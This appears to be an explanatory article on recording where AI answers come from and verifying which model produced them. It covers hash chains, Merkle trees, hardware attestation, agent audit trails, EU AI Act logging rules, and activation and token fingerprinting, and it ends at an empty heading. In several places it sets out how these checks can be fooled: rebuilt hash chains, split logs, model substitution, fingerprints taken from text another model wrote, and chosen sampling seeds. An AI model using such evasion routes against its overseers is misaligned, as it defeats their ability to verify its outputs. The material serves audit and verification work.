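# Recording where AI outputs come from and auditing changes to AI models

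## What needs to be recorded, and how can a record be made hard to alter?

A provenance record shows which model, settings, inputs and sources produced one output of an AI system. A log is a time-ordered series of records about many events, which may include answers to users and changes to the model itself. Both matter because people now bring serious questions to large language models, which generate text from patterns in their training data, and sometimes dispute the answers months later, when the system may have changed. In *LAAF*, a review of 122 studies, Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) point out that providers update models and safety layers after release, while the organisations using the models alter prompts and document collections, so the system a regulator inspects may not be the one running a week later. They add that deployments routinely lack a traceable record of how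 an output was produced.

Suppose an applicant asks a benefits office's AI assistant whether she qualifies for an allowance, and it replies that she is ineligible because she already receives another benefit. Four months later, a welfare adviser correctly tells her that the rules contain no such restriction. Her complaint raises the questions of what produced the answer, whether anyone had changed the system beforehand, whether a different system would have given the same answer, and who can correct the outcome.

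Real models make mistakes of this kind. The Open Data Institute, a research body in London, tested leading models on more than 22,000 synthetic questions about British public services, using the benchmark described in *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026). One model, GPT-OSS-20B, wrongly stated that people who receive other benefits for a child cannot claim Guardian's Allowance, a payment for those who bring up a child whose parents have died. The British government's chatbot, GOV.UK Chat, instead overstated eligibility soon after its launch in May 2026. According to LBC's *New government AI chatbot accused of offering 'misleading' tax advice*, it told a tax expert that tax-free childcare has no upper income limit, when parents lose it at £100,000.

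### The parts of a deployed system

The text of a wrong answer is not enough to determine what caused the error. The model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it turns input into output, are one of several possible causes.

| Part | What it does | How it could have misled the applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Turn the input into probabilities for the next piece of text | Training left the model with a muddled version of the rule |
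| Adapter | Adds a small set of extra weights that specialise the model | The office trained it on last year's guidance |
| System prompt | Gives the operator's standing instructions, ahead of the user's message | A new line tells the model to discourage doubtful claims |
| Sampling settings | Control how the software picks among probable words | An unlikely "not" came up by chance |
| Retrieval index | Supplies documents that match the question | The search returned the page for another allowance |
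| Tools | Let the model call other programs, such as a case database | The database held an out-of-date entry about her |
| Filters | Block, redirect or trim inputs and outputs | A filter cut the sentence about exceptions |

Everything in the table except the weights and the adapter belongs to the system's configuration. In GOV.UK Chat, for example, retrieval determines what content the model sees, as *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) explains. The developers tested several models for matching questions to pages by meaning, then added a weighting scheme that favours current and relevant types of document. The latest version uses Anthropic's Claude models through Amazon's Bedrock platform, according to *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). A civil servant who adjusted the weighting scheme could therefore put a different page in front of Claude and change an answer about eligibility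 without any change at Anthropic or Amazon.

### Why a model's name is not enough

An office that records only its model's name may not be able to tell later which model it used, because providers change the model behind some names. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, studied nine companies that sell access to their own models and seven hosts that serve other companies' models. They found that DeepSeek kept the name deepseek-chat while the model behind it changed across ten documented releases in nineteen months. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists updates to the model behind the name chat-latest on 24 June, 6 August and 7 October 2026. An applicant who asked a question in early August and an investigator who repeated it in late October would have used different models under the same name.

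Other model names always refer to the same set of weights, which helps, but the rest of the system can still change. In *Model IDs and versioning*, Anthropic promises not to update the weights or configuration of an existing model ID. However, the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around the model can change, and this occasionally causes minor differences in behaviour. OpenAI made a more significant change in September 2026. Three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, it fixed an image-encoding bug that had degraded how both models understood images. It kept the model names the same and advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. If the applicant had uploaded a photograph of her award letter, the date of her question would have mattered as much as the model's name.

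Product names and model weights do not always correspond one to one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two products with identical weights and different safeguards. Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) that the earlier Fable 5 hands certain requests about biology, chemistry and computer security to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. A question about an allowance is unlikely to trigger that safeguard, but it shows that the model a customer requests and the model that replies can differ by design.

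Where the model runs also matters. Abraham and Bucknall note that Microsoft's Azure service runs the same GPT-5 models as OpenAI's own interface but adds content filters by default. Together AI publishes the numerical precision at which it runs the open model gpt-oss-120b, but Groq does not. Hosts often round a model's weights to save memory, which engineers call quantization. *Forty Questions* (2026) lists this rounding, default system prompts and reasoning settings among the things that can change a model's answers while its name stays the same. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) defines a hosted model by eight items, including the provider, the amount of text it accepts and the time of measurement. The paper's evidence comes from one company's sample of traffic in late 2025, and it covers speed, price and reliability far better than the quality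 of answers. Still, a lower limit on text could lose the one paragraph that the applicant's case depended on.

Outsiders can do little to close the gap. Abraham and Bucknall found that all nine providers used versioned names, but none published information that would let an outsider verify that the system now answering is the one in the provider's safety report. A single rater scored the providers from public material, so the finding covers what providers disclose, not what they record internally. Publishing such information is clearly technically possible. The host Replicate identifies every version of a model by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available, although a caller still has to trust Replicate to run the version it names.

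### Hashes, signatures and commitments

A hash is a short fingerprint of data that changes if the data change at all. The common hash function SHA-256 turns an input of any length, from one word to a file of model weights, into 256 bits. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Anyone can compute these values in an instant, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same hash. If the benefits office stores hashes of its weights, system prompt and retrieval index alongside each answer, it can later show exactly which versions were in use. It must also keep the files themselves, because a hash can confirm that an old system prompt is the right one, but nobody can reconstruct the prompt from it.

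Publishing a hash also creates a commitment, which binds someone to data without revealing them. The office could publish the hash of its system prompt in March and disclose the prompt only to a tribunal in July, and the tribunal could check that the two match. *AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026), a small program for logging AI-assisted work, uses hashes similarly, in that an entry can contain the hash of a confidential document instead of the document. If the data are easy to guess, however, someone can find them by hashing each candidate and comparing the result with the published hash. If the only unknown on a form is a date of birth, a century of birthdays gives about 36,500 candidates, and a laptop can hash them all in well under a second. To prevent this, the person making the commitment can mix a long random number into the data before hashing and reveal the number later, with the data.

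Neither device shows who produced a record, but a digital signature does. The signer creates this code with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. A valid signature from the office shows that a holder of the office's key signed exactly these bytes. It does not show when they were signed, and the office could sign a revised version next month that would pass the same check. *NovaFabric* (2026), a system for recording the runs of AI agents, therefore combines its signatures with a trusted timestamp, for which an outside authority signs the hash of a record together with the time.

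### A chain of three entries

Signing entries one by one leaves the log as a whole unprotected, since someone could remove an entry or swap two of them. A hash chain links them. Each entry's hash covers the entry and the hash before it:

h₁ = H(entry₁, h₀)

h₂ = H(entry₂, h₁)

h₃ = H(entry₃, h₂)

Here H is the hash function and h₀ is an agreed starting value. Suppose entry 1 records that the office started the assistant with version 7 of its system prompt. Entry 2 records that the assistant told the applicant she was ineligible, and entry 3 records that the office installed version 8 of the prompt two days later.

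Now an employee changes "ineligible" in entry 2 to "possibly eligible". If he changes nothing else, anyone who recomputes H(entry₂, h₁) gets a value different from the stored h₂, and the check fails at that entry. A more careful forger also replaces h₂ with the new value, h₂′, and then has to replace h₃, because h₃′ = H(entry₃, h₂′) differs from h₃ even though entry 3 is unchanged. In a longer log, he would have to recompute every later hash. This takes almost no time, and the forged log passes every internal check. Only a comparison with the original h₃ exposes the forgery, so someone outside the forger's control has to keep a copy of that value.

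Nakrani edited, reordered, deleted or inserted entries in 2,000 test logs, and verification caught the tampering every time. The protection took about 22 millionths of a second per entry. The tests did not include a forger who rebuilds the rest of the chain, an attack that Nakrani says his program cannot detect without an outside copy of the latest hash. *Telemetry and Concealment in Self-Adapting Generative AI* (2026) reports a test of this attack on a chain covering ten successive versions of a model's weights. The simulated forger changed the third version by 0.01 and recomputed everything from there. All eight hashes from the third to the tenth changed, and a verifier could detect the forgery from the tenth alone, but only if they had kept the genuine tenth hash for comparison.

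The outside copy covers only entries made before it was sent. If the office sends its latest hash to an auditor each midnight, it can still rewrite the current day's entries, or delete the last few and leave a shorter chain that looks valid. Sending the hash more often shortens the period in which entries can be changed undetected.

It also matters who the outsider is. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) gives the example of Amazon's CloudTrail, which protects cloud logs with hashes but requires users to trust Amazon as the operator. That assumption fails when the operator is a party to the dispute, and the benefits office is in the same position in a dispute with the applicant. An older technique, developed by the cryptographers Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey, protects against intruders. The logging machine replaces its secret key after each entry and destroys the old one, so an intruder who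 takes over the machine in April finds no key with which to forge the entries for March. This protects the office, but it does much less for the applicant if the office kept the first key, from which it can derive all the others.

### Proving one entry among a million

A hash chain is awkward when one person wants proof about one entry. To connect her entry to the latest hash, the applicant would need all the later entries, which would disclose information about other people. Verifying them should take little time, since Nakrani's program verified 100,000 entries in 1.2 seconds.

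A Merkle tree lets an applicant check that her entry is in the log without seeing the other entries. The software hashes each entry, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash remains, called the root. With four entries, the proof for entry 3 consists of the hash of entry 4 and the joint hash of entries 1 and 2. The applicant hashes her own entry, combines it with the hash of entry 4, combines the result with the joint hash, and checks that she arrives at the root. Each doubling of the log adds one level to the tree and one hash to the proof, so a log of a million entries (about 2²⁰) needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. The random numbers that protect commitments can also keep her from guessing other entries from their hashes.

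The method works on a large scale. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates websites use to prove their identity to browsers, is built on Merkle trees and now covers billions of certificates, according to *Right to History* (2026). The method can also run on modest equipment. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) describes a version that processes more than 130,000 entries a second and uses less than 5 megabytes of memory on a log of 100,000 entries.

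Merkle trees can also prove that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries in the same order, with new entries only at the end. A dishonest operator can still cheat by keeping two logs and giving the root of one to the auditor and the root of the other to the applicant. Each log is internally consistent, so the deception is discovered only if the auditor and the applicant compare roots. Public log systems therefore need a routine for comparing roots or having independent witnesses countersign them. The prototype in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026), which stores AI policy decisions, has neither.

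### Trusted hardware

These methods protect an entry after it is written, but they give no evidence that the model named in the entry is the model that ran. Some processors can supply that evidence using a trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated part of the processor whose contents the machine's operator should be unable to read or alter. The processor hashes software and data as it loads them, and can then sign the hash with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. A checker compares the hash in this signed statement, called an attestation, with the hash of an approved version.

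*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) applies the idea to public funding decisions, which are close to the applicant's case. Under that design an outsider can verify that:

- the attestation carries a genuine hardware signature;
- the approved model, scoring rubric and prompt were the ones in the protected environment;
- the output is the same as when the model generated it;
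- the file that the model assessed is the file that the agency received;
- a trusted timestamp predates any dispute.

The outsider never sees the weights. Under some conditions, a benefits office could offer the same assurance about a claim form and a system prompt. If the office rents its model from another company, that company has to run the protected hardware. The attestation covers only what is inside the protected environment, so it doesn't cover a retrieval index kept elsewhere. The checker also has to trust the processor's manufacturer and the strength of the isolation, instead of the office.

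### Unaltered, complete and true

Cryptography ensures only that a record is unaltered, meaning that it still matches what its maker first wrote. The record may still be incomplete, if something that belongs in it is missing, or false, if it doesn't match what happened.

If the log has no entry for the applicant's question, its hashes, signatures and Merkle proofs will still verify, because they cover only recorded events. An employee may have switched logging off, or the server may have crashed after sending the answer but before saving the entry. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* addresses the crash with a prototype that makes explicit whether each request's record has reached durable storage, and measures the path from acknowledging a decision to recovering its record. Detecting deliberate omission calls for evidence from outside the log. For example, if the assistant had given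 the applicant a signed receipt with its answer, she could show that an entry should exist.

A record can be false even if nobody lies. The office's software might copy the model's name from its own settings file into each entry, while the provider sends some requests to a substitute model. The chain would then preserve the false entries unaltered. Nakrani acknowledges that his program attests to what someone recorded and assumes the recording was honest. Hardware attestation narrows this gap because the processor measures what it loads instead of relying on a settings file, but the assurance depends on the hardware's design and the secrecy of its keys.

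A record can also be accurate when the answer it records is wrong. An entry showing that the assistant told the applicant she was ineligible is accurate even though she was eligible, and she will need that entry when she challenges the office.

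## What should the record of one answer contain?

The applicant's entry has to contain enough information for someone who was not there to work out why the assistant told her she was ineligible. A transcript alone is not enough. Chaturvedi and colleagues use the term output-level provenance for a record of the model version, prompt, retrieved documents, configuration and uncertainty behind each output. The table adapts that list to the benefits office and adds a sampling seed, a time and a signature.

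| Field | What the office stores | What it lets an investigator establish |
|---|---|---|
| Weights hash | Hash of the model file and any adapter; for a rented model, the exact model ID that the provider returned | Whether the model available for testing today matches the one in the record |
| Configuration hash | One hash for the whole configuration and one for each part | Whether anyone has since changed the prompt, filters, tools or index |
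| Input | Her message and the earlier turns of the conversation | Whether she left out a fact, or gave it and the answer ignored it |
| Retrieved passages | Identifier, version and hash of each passage, in the order the model received them | Whether the correct rule was in front of the model |
| Sampling seed | The number that fixes the software's random choices | Whether the error was a matter of chance |
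| Output | The text before and after filtering | Whether the model or a filter introduced the error |
| Time | A timestamp from an outside authority | Which guidance applied that day, and which updates came before it |
| Signature | A code made with the office's private key | That a holder of the office's key vouched for the record |

The record should contain a separate hash for each part of the configuration, because a single hash for the whole configuration would show only that something changed. If the hashes for the prompt, filters and tools match but the one for the index does not, the investigator can fetch the old index from the archive and compare its pages with today's.

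The seed matters because it determines the pseudo-random numbers the software uses to pick each word. If the model gave "can" a probability of 92% and "cannot" 8% after "you", a draw of 0.40 would produce "can" and a draw of 0.95 would produce "cannot". The investigator can repeat the original draw with the stored seed, then try a hundred fresh seeds to see how often the error recurs. About eight wrong answers would suggest chance, and a hundred would suggest a problem with the prompt, the passages or the weights. An exact repeat also needs the same software and often the same hardware, since tiny rounding differences can change which word is picked when the choice is close. If a hosted model doesn't accept a seed, the investigator can rely only on repeated runs.

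Uncertainty is harder to record, because the office has to choose a way to measure it. Chaturvedi and colleagues work through two methods with a clinical question, and both carry over to benefits. In the first, the software asks the same question ten times and groups the answers by meaning. If seven answers go one way, two another and one a third, the entropy, a measure of spread, is

−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.80.

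Ten matching answers would score 0, and three groups can score at most ln 3, or about 1.10. The second method measures the share of an answer's claims that reference documents support. If the guidance supports three claims out of four, the score is 0.75. An office that sends answers scoring below 0.85 to a member of staff should have sent this one too, and a record containing both the score and the threshold would show that it had skipped its own check. Either method can miss errors when used alone, because ten identical wrong answers have an entropy of zero and the second score is only as reliable as the reference documents.

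No standard calls for the office to store these items in this form. Chaturvedi and colleagues searched the literature up to March 2026 and rated logging and retrieval as mature but output-level provenance as "emerging". They found no standardised schema for provenance at that level and no templates for such records. Their rating is based on published work, so some companies may use good formats privately. But without a shared format, an investigator must learn each supplier's field names, and an office that changes supplier may be unable to compare its old records with its new ones.

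### Linking evidence to a conclusion

A list of fields works for one question and one answer. A real claim may also draw on a payment history or an income calculation, and the investigator then needs to know which piece of evidence fed which step. Nakrani designed AuditWeave around these links. Every entry has one of six types:

- a source, such as a guidance page or a payment table;
- a retrieval, which selects source material to answer a query;
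- a transformation, such as adding monthly payments into a yearly total;
- an inference, in which a model produces an output;
- a decision, here "ineligible";
- an attestation, in which a person reviews an earlier entry and signs it off.

Each entry names the person, model or program responsible and points to the entries it depended on. A reviewer starts from "ineligible" and follows the pointers back to the model's output, the search and the guidance page. If the decision also relied on her yearly income, a second branch leads through the calculation to the payment table. Nakrani wanted a monitoring tool for the reviewer who must explain a single conclusion, whereas many existing tools serve the engineers who run a system.

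Recording an entry takes 93 times as long as adding it to an unprotected list, but that is only about 0.02% of the duration of a model call lasting a tenth of a second. Following the longest possible trail, through 100,000 entries, took 110 milliseconds. Insertion is the subtlest kind of tampering that Nakrani tried, because a forger can give the false entry the correct preceding hash. Verification still fails at the next genuine entry, because its stored hash doesn't match the false entry now before it.

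Nakrani says the perfect detection rate follows from how a hash chain works, so the trials mainly confirm that his code is sound. He measured speed and detection on a single processor core but did not test whether the program helps reviewers explain decisions faster or more accurately. Sign-offs are also weaker than they sound because he has not yet added the digital signatures he plans for individual reviewers.

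### When the assistant is an agent

An AI agent plans a task and carries it out by calling other programs, sometimes passing parts of the work to other agents. If the office's assistant were an agent, the applicant's wrong answer might have come about like this:

1. A coordinating agent receives her question, with permission to read her case but not to change it.
2. It queries the case database with her reference number and the date, and the database returns one existing benefit.
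3. It passes the eligibility question and that result to a second agent, which handles rules.
4. The rules agent searches the guidance for the two benefits together. The search times out and returns nothing.
5. The rules agent treats the empty result as a prohibition, and the coordinating agent sends her the word "ineligible".

The fault is between steps 4 and 5, and the investigator needs the search terms, the empty result and the message passed between the agents to find it. A log of inputs and outputs would hold only her question and the final answer, so the investigator would probably blame the model's knowledge of the rules.

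Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) wrote a report on managing agents to accompany the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of AI safety research priorities. They define auditability as the principle that authorised parties can reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, both during a task and afterwards. They ask developers to log inputs, tool calls, parameters, outputs and outcomes, along with reasoning traces that cover how the agent divided up its goal, which plans it rejected and how retrieved information affected its decisions. Because a model generates these traces, an investigator needs to check them against the tool calls.

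A handover can split the record between organizations. If another company runs the rules agent, the office may hold steps 1 to 3 and that company step 4, with nothing to link them. Bengio and colleagues make whoever operates the orchestration layer, the software that assigns work among agents, responsible for keeping the trail coherent. That operator could attach one case number to every call and require each agent to return it. The trail must also show on whose behalf an agent acted and with what permission. This is hard when the software creates an agent for one small task and deletes it moments later, so their report recommends credentials limited in scope and time.

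Some of this evidence can come from outside the agent's own log. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, for example, signs every web request it sends, which lets the receiving service verify where the request came from. If the benefits agent did the same, the case database could keep its own copy of the signed query. Then, if the office removed step 2 from its log, the database would still have a record of it.

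Bengio and colleagues gathered these practices from companies and governments and did not test them against each other. Some of the report's descriptions are generous. For example, it says IBM's AGENTSAFE framework makes logs "tamper-proof" with a cryptographic chain of evidence, whereas Nakrani claims only that a chain makes tampering detectable.

A full list of tool calls can still miss what the staff did. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs, model versions and tool calls are insufficient for high-risk work, because many serious failures come from confused roles, poor delegation and a lack of actual oversight. If an official approved the agent's decision to refuse the applicant, the record should therefore show what was on the official's screen, whether he could have overruled the agent, and what he did. This is the paper's interpretation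 of the law, and the text of Article 12 does not list these items.

### What the system left out

A list of the passages the model received can be accurate and still mislead a reviewer. Suppose the office's search found nine passages for the applicant's question, and the ranking software passed four to the model. All four concerned a different allowance, which does exclude people who receive other benefits. The correct rule was in the sixth passage, which the software had dropped because the page was more than two years old. A reviewer who sees only the four passages will think the guidance supported the answer, and may uphold that answer.

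In *The Chancellor Trap*, Niu (2026) calls for a right to audit "negative provenance", the record of what a system found and did not use. Niu compares AI systems with the officials who controlled which documents reached China's emperors and so gained power over decisions that were formally the emperor's. The proposed evidence bundle contains the material that entered the model's context, the candidates that the ranking removed, and the passages that a length limit cut short. Each exclusion carries a standard code for the reason, such as redundancy, wrong jurisdiction, age or length.

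A year, a subject tag, the ranking scores and the code are often enough to show a reviewer where to look, so the bundle need not reproduce every rejected document. Niu applies the same idea to the case file in welfare systems, where the bundle also lists personal data that the software retrieved and then excluded or gave less weight. If the database held a letter confirming the applicant's entitlement and the software skipped it as a duplicate, the reviewer would see that.

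A single dropped passage may be chance, but an auditor who counts the exclusion codes across 10,000 answers can find out whether the age limit regularly removes pages about exceptions. The office can do this without access to the model's weights, because the selection happens before the model runs.

The method cannot list pages that the search never found. To look for them, the investigator needs the original query and the index version so that she can run a wider search over the same collection. An exclusion code also doesn't prove that the exclusion was right. For example, "redundant" shows which rule the software applied, but the excluded passage may have differed from the retained one in an important sentence.

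Niu proposes negative provenance without testing it. Niu cites 2024 research in which legal search tools gave false answers in roughly 17% to 33% of cases, even though they retrieved real documents. This finding is a good reason to inspect retrieval, but it doesn't show that excluded documents caused the errors. Niu's own statistics cover how often AI failures become public in ten countries, so they don't show whether reviewers who see exclusions make better decisions.

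### Keeping the record without exposing the applicant

A record detailed enough to explain the answer also contains a lot about the person who asked. The applicant may have mentioned her health, her children or her rent. The agent's database queries contain her reference number, and even a list of retrieved public pages can be revealing if one of them is about leaving a violent partner. Bengio and colleagues cite Google's warning that logs need their own protection, because the sensitive inputs and tool parameters they hold make them targets for attackers.

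One way to protect the user's privacy is to divide the record. The weights hash, configuration hash and time can go into the log as they are, because they reveal little about the user. The question, answer, tool parameters and list of passages go into a separate encrypted store, and the log receives only a cryptographic commitment to each. Someone could guess a short question and check the guess against its commitment, so each commitment should include a secret random number.

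The office must then decide who may open the store. The applicant has an obvious claim to her own record, and the official handling her complaint needs it too. An auditor counting exclusion codes can usually work without names. The model's supplier may need the prompt and passages to reproduce a fault, but it seldom needs to know whose case it was. Opening a record should create a log entry, so the applicant can later find out who read it. Bengio and colleagues describe two layers that would suit this arrangement, a secured internal log and a simpler ledger where users can inspect what an agent did for them.

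Deletion is the harder problem, because lawfully removing an entry breaks a hash chain in the same way as an attempt to hide it. If the office deletes entry 2 of the three-entry chain, verification fails at entry 3. Verification also fails if the office blanks the text of entry 2 but keeps its hash, because the verifier recomputes each hash from the entry's contents.

The divided record avoids this. Entry 2 never contained the applicant's words, only the commitment

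c = H(r, text),

where r is the random number. To erase her question, the office deletes the text and r from the encrypted store and leaves c in the log. Every hash in the chain still matches, and without r nobody can test guesses against c. The office should also add an entry stating who ordered the deletion, when and on what authority. Otherwise, an official who wanted to bury a mistake could erase the text and call it privacy.

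After erasure, the office can no longer show what it told her. If it gave her r and a copy of the exchange at the time, she can still prove that her copy is genuine by computing c herself and comparing it with the c in the log. Whether the c left in the log still counts as personal data depends on data-protection law, and the office would be wise to settle this before building the log.

Records that have reached the end of their term are easier to handle. The office can delete the oldest part of the chain, keep its last hash as the new starting value, and verify everything after it as before. It should not delete them while she still has time to challenge the answer.

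### What the EU AI Act requires

If the benefits office is in the European Union, the AI Act will set a minimum for some of this. The law's strictest rules apply to high-risk systems, which include those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that the European Commission's draft guidelines leave limited room to argue that a system is not high-risk, which would include an office's argument that its assistant only gives information. Under the draft, having a human in the decision process does not by itself take a system out of the high-risk class, and neither does a disclaimer in the terms of use if the product's presentation promotes a high-risk use. Systems that perform narrow procedural or preparatory tasks are exempt unless they profile people.

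Article 12, one of three articles in the EU AI Act that deal with logs, requires that high-risk systems can record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after its release and oversee its operation. These purposes don't include explaining one answer to one applicant, although a log that serves them may help with that.

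The article leaves most of the contents open, and aai-institute's *Record keeping* notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record. The article does set minimum fields for one category, remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those systems must log the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. Readers sometimes mistake this for a general rule. For example, BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, a company's unfinished compliance guide, lists the four items as minimum requirements for all high-risk systems. If a benefits office followed only that list, it would not have to log the system prompt or the retrieved passages, and without them it could not explain the applicant's answer.

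Article 19 of the EU AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the provider to keep the logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose and lasts at least six months, unless other law, especially data-protection law, provides otherwise. The provider is the organisation that develops a system or puts its own name on it. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. An office that commissions an assistant and launches it under its own name may be both provider and deployer.

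The applicant learned of the mistake after four months, so a six-month log would still have contained her answer. If she had met the adviser three months later, the office could already have deleted it. Because the retention period must suit the system's purpose, she has a good argument that a benefits log should be kept for at least as long as applicants have the right to challenge a decision.

None of these high-risk obligations applies yet, because the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), they will apply to both providers and deployers from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in the listed areas, which include benefits, and from 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in regulated products such as medical devices. Chaturvedi and colleagues state that the obligations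 have applied since 2 August 2026, but that was the original date. The delay gives Europe's standards bodies time to publish technical standards, which could supply the missing schema, but the new dates will hold even if the standards are late.

According to Legal 500, a high-risk system already in use before its compliance date falls under the AI Act only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A benefits office that launched its assistant in 2026 and left the design largely alone could therefore run it for about four years before the Act required it to log anything.

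## How can an outsider check which model produced an answer?

The office's record may name a model that never ran, for example because a supplier billed for one model and ran a cheaper one. A welfare adviser helping the applicant, or an expert working for a tribunal, needs a way to check the record without relying on the office. The obvious test is to give the named model the same input and see whether it gives the same answer.

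### Why an exact replay fails

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. With three significant digits, (1000 + 4) + 4 comes to 1000, because each 4 is rounded away, but 1000 + (4 + 4) comes to 1010. A language model carries out billions of additions for every token (a word or piece of a word) it produces. Their order depends on the processor, the software and how many other requests the server is handling (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025, *DiFR*). Some models also send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. In these models, other people's requests can affect which sub-networks process the applicant's question.

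Most of these differences are tiny, but one that changes the choice between two almost equally likely tokens may change everything after it. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, gave the model Qwen-3-235B the same input 1,000 times. It produced 80 different outputs, even though the software used greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, also used greedy decoding when they sent 100 prompts to several companies that host open models and ran the same models themselves, and their outputs never exactly matched the companies' outputs.

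Thinking Machines Lab also showed how to remove much of this variation, using software that adds numbers in the same order no matter how busy the server is. An office that ran its own model on fixed hardware could use this software, and an auditor with an identical machine could then require an exact match. But most hosts mix processor types and write their own software, so an auditor who reruns a prompt and gets a different answer can conclude very little about which model the host used.

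A useful check has to tolerate differences caused by rounding and still catch those caused by faults in how a model is run. Karvonen and colleagues point to a bug at Anthropic that for weeks stopped its software from choosing the most likely tokens, so Thai or Chinese characters turned up in answers to English questions. When Moonshot AI compared companies hosting its Kimi K2 model with a reference version, some reached only 61–72% similarity in how the model called tools.

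### Comparing the numbers inside the model

One approach is to compare activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes on the way to each token. They show small differences as small differences, whereas a changed word looks the same whether rounding or a different model caused it. Storing them all is impractical, since the last layer's activations for 100,000 long queries to a 70-billion-parameter model would fill 6.7 terabytes. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, shrink them about a thousandfold. The check runs as follows:

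1. While the model writes, the host looks at the last layer's activations once every 32 tokens and keeps the 128 largest.
2. The host packs their positions and values into 258 bytes and sends these with the answer.
3. The checker feeds the question and the finished answer together into a trusted copy of the model.
4. The checker finds the same activations in the copy and counts how many of the 128 disagree.

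The host keeps the largest values because rounding distorts small ones most. The packing works because exactly one polynomial of degree 127 or less passes through 128 points. Storing each point's position and value would take six bytes per point, while storing the polynomial's 128 coefficients takes only two bytes per point. The third step is quick because the copy can process all the tokens at once, whereas the original model had to produce them one after another.

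Computers store each activation as a scale and a string of digits, like 3.2 × 10⁴. An answer fails if the scales differ at more than 38 of the 128 points, or if the digits differ too much where the scales match. In tests on models including Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, the scales in honest runs on different processors and software never differed at more than 28 points. When the checker used a different model from the host, they differed at 125 or more. Ong and colleagues also tested hidden system prompts. One, an instruction to avoid discussing homelessness and poverty, caused at least 74 mismatches.

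The method made no errors in these tests, and it needs little time or storage. On a 13-billion-parameter model, it took the host about a quarter of a millisecond per token, and a check took 81 milliseconds. An answer of a hundred tokens would add about a kilobyte to the office's record. The changes tested were fairly large, however. Ong and colleagues report that 8-bit and 16-bit versions of a model lie close together on their measure, and they expect small prompt edits or light retraining to be much harder to detect.

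Karvonen and colleagues improve on the sensitivity with a method they call Activation-DiFR. Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 activations per token in its last layer. Instead of picking out the largest, the host computes a few weighted sums of all 4,096, perhaps eight of them, using random weights that the checker can regenerate from a shared number. In mathematical terms this is a random projection,

f = Pa,

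where a is the list of activations, P the table of random weights and f the short fingerprint. A result called the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees that such projections roughly preserve distances, so if two sets of activations are far apart, their fingerprints will usually be far apart too. The checker measures the distance between the host's fingerprint and its own. For the same accuracy, this needed 25–75% less data than TOPLOC.

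### The right model, but the wrong author

Matching activations show that the model can produce those activations from a text, but not that it wrote the text. Suppose an official at the benefits office types "You are ineligible" by hand, feeds the sentence through the genuine model and saves the resulting activations. An auditor who repeats the calculation will get the same activations, and the answer will pass. Karvonen and colleagues raise this objection to every method that compares activations, including their own.

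Karvonen and colleagues argue that a host that wants valid fingerprints has to run the correct model anyway, so it saves nothing by using a worse one. Some hosts might reply that this is probably a weaker deterrent than it sounds, since the paper also says that processing finished text is often three to five times faster than generating it.

A host could let a small model write the answer, pass the text through the large one to collect fingerprints, and still save money. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that TOPLOC cannot detect this. The economic defence also would not stop an official who wants a particular answer and doesn't mind the cost.

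Token-DiFR, the other method in the paper, uses the sampling seed to check which tokens were chosen. Many serving programs choose a token by adding random noise to every candidate's score and taking the highest total, which gives each token the same probability it would have in the single random draw described earlier. Anyone who knows the seed can regenerate the noise.

Suppose the model scores "can" at 2.44 and "cannot" at 0, which corresponds to probabilities of 92% and 8%. The seed gives noise of 0.30 for "can" and 1.10 for "cannot", so the totals are 2.74 and 1.10, and an honest host should have written "can". If the record says "cannot", the gap is

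2.74 − 1.10 = 1.64.

If the noise for "cannot" had been 2.735, the gap would have been only 0.005, and rounding could easily explain the switch. In honest runs of Llama 3.1 8B, only about one token in a thousand had a gap above 0.12, so a gap of 1.64 on the word that decided the applicant's case would be suspicious. A single large gap would not be conclusive, so the checker averages the gaps over many tokens.

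This largely meets the objection. Over 98% of tokens matched exactly between host and checker, so a forger can change very little. But someone other than the host should choose the seed. If "cannot" has a probability of 8%, a host that can pick seeds will find one that produces it after about a dozen tries, and the answer will pass the check. The applicant's software could send a seed with her question, or the office could commit to a list of seeds in advance.

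### How many tokens a check needs

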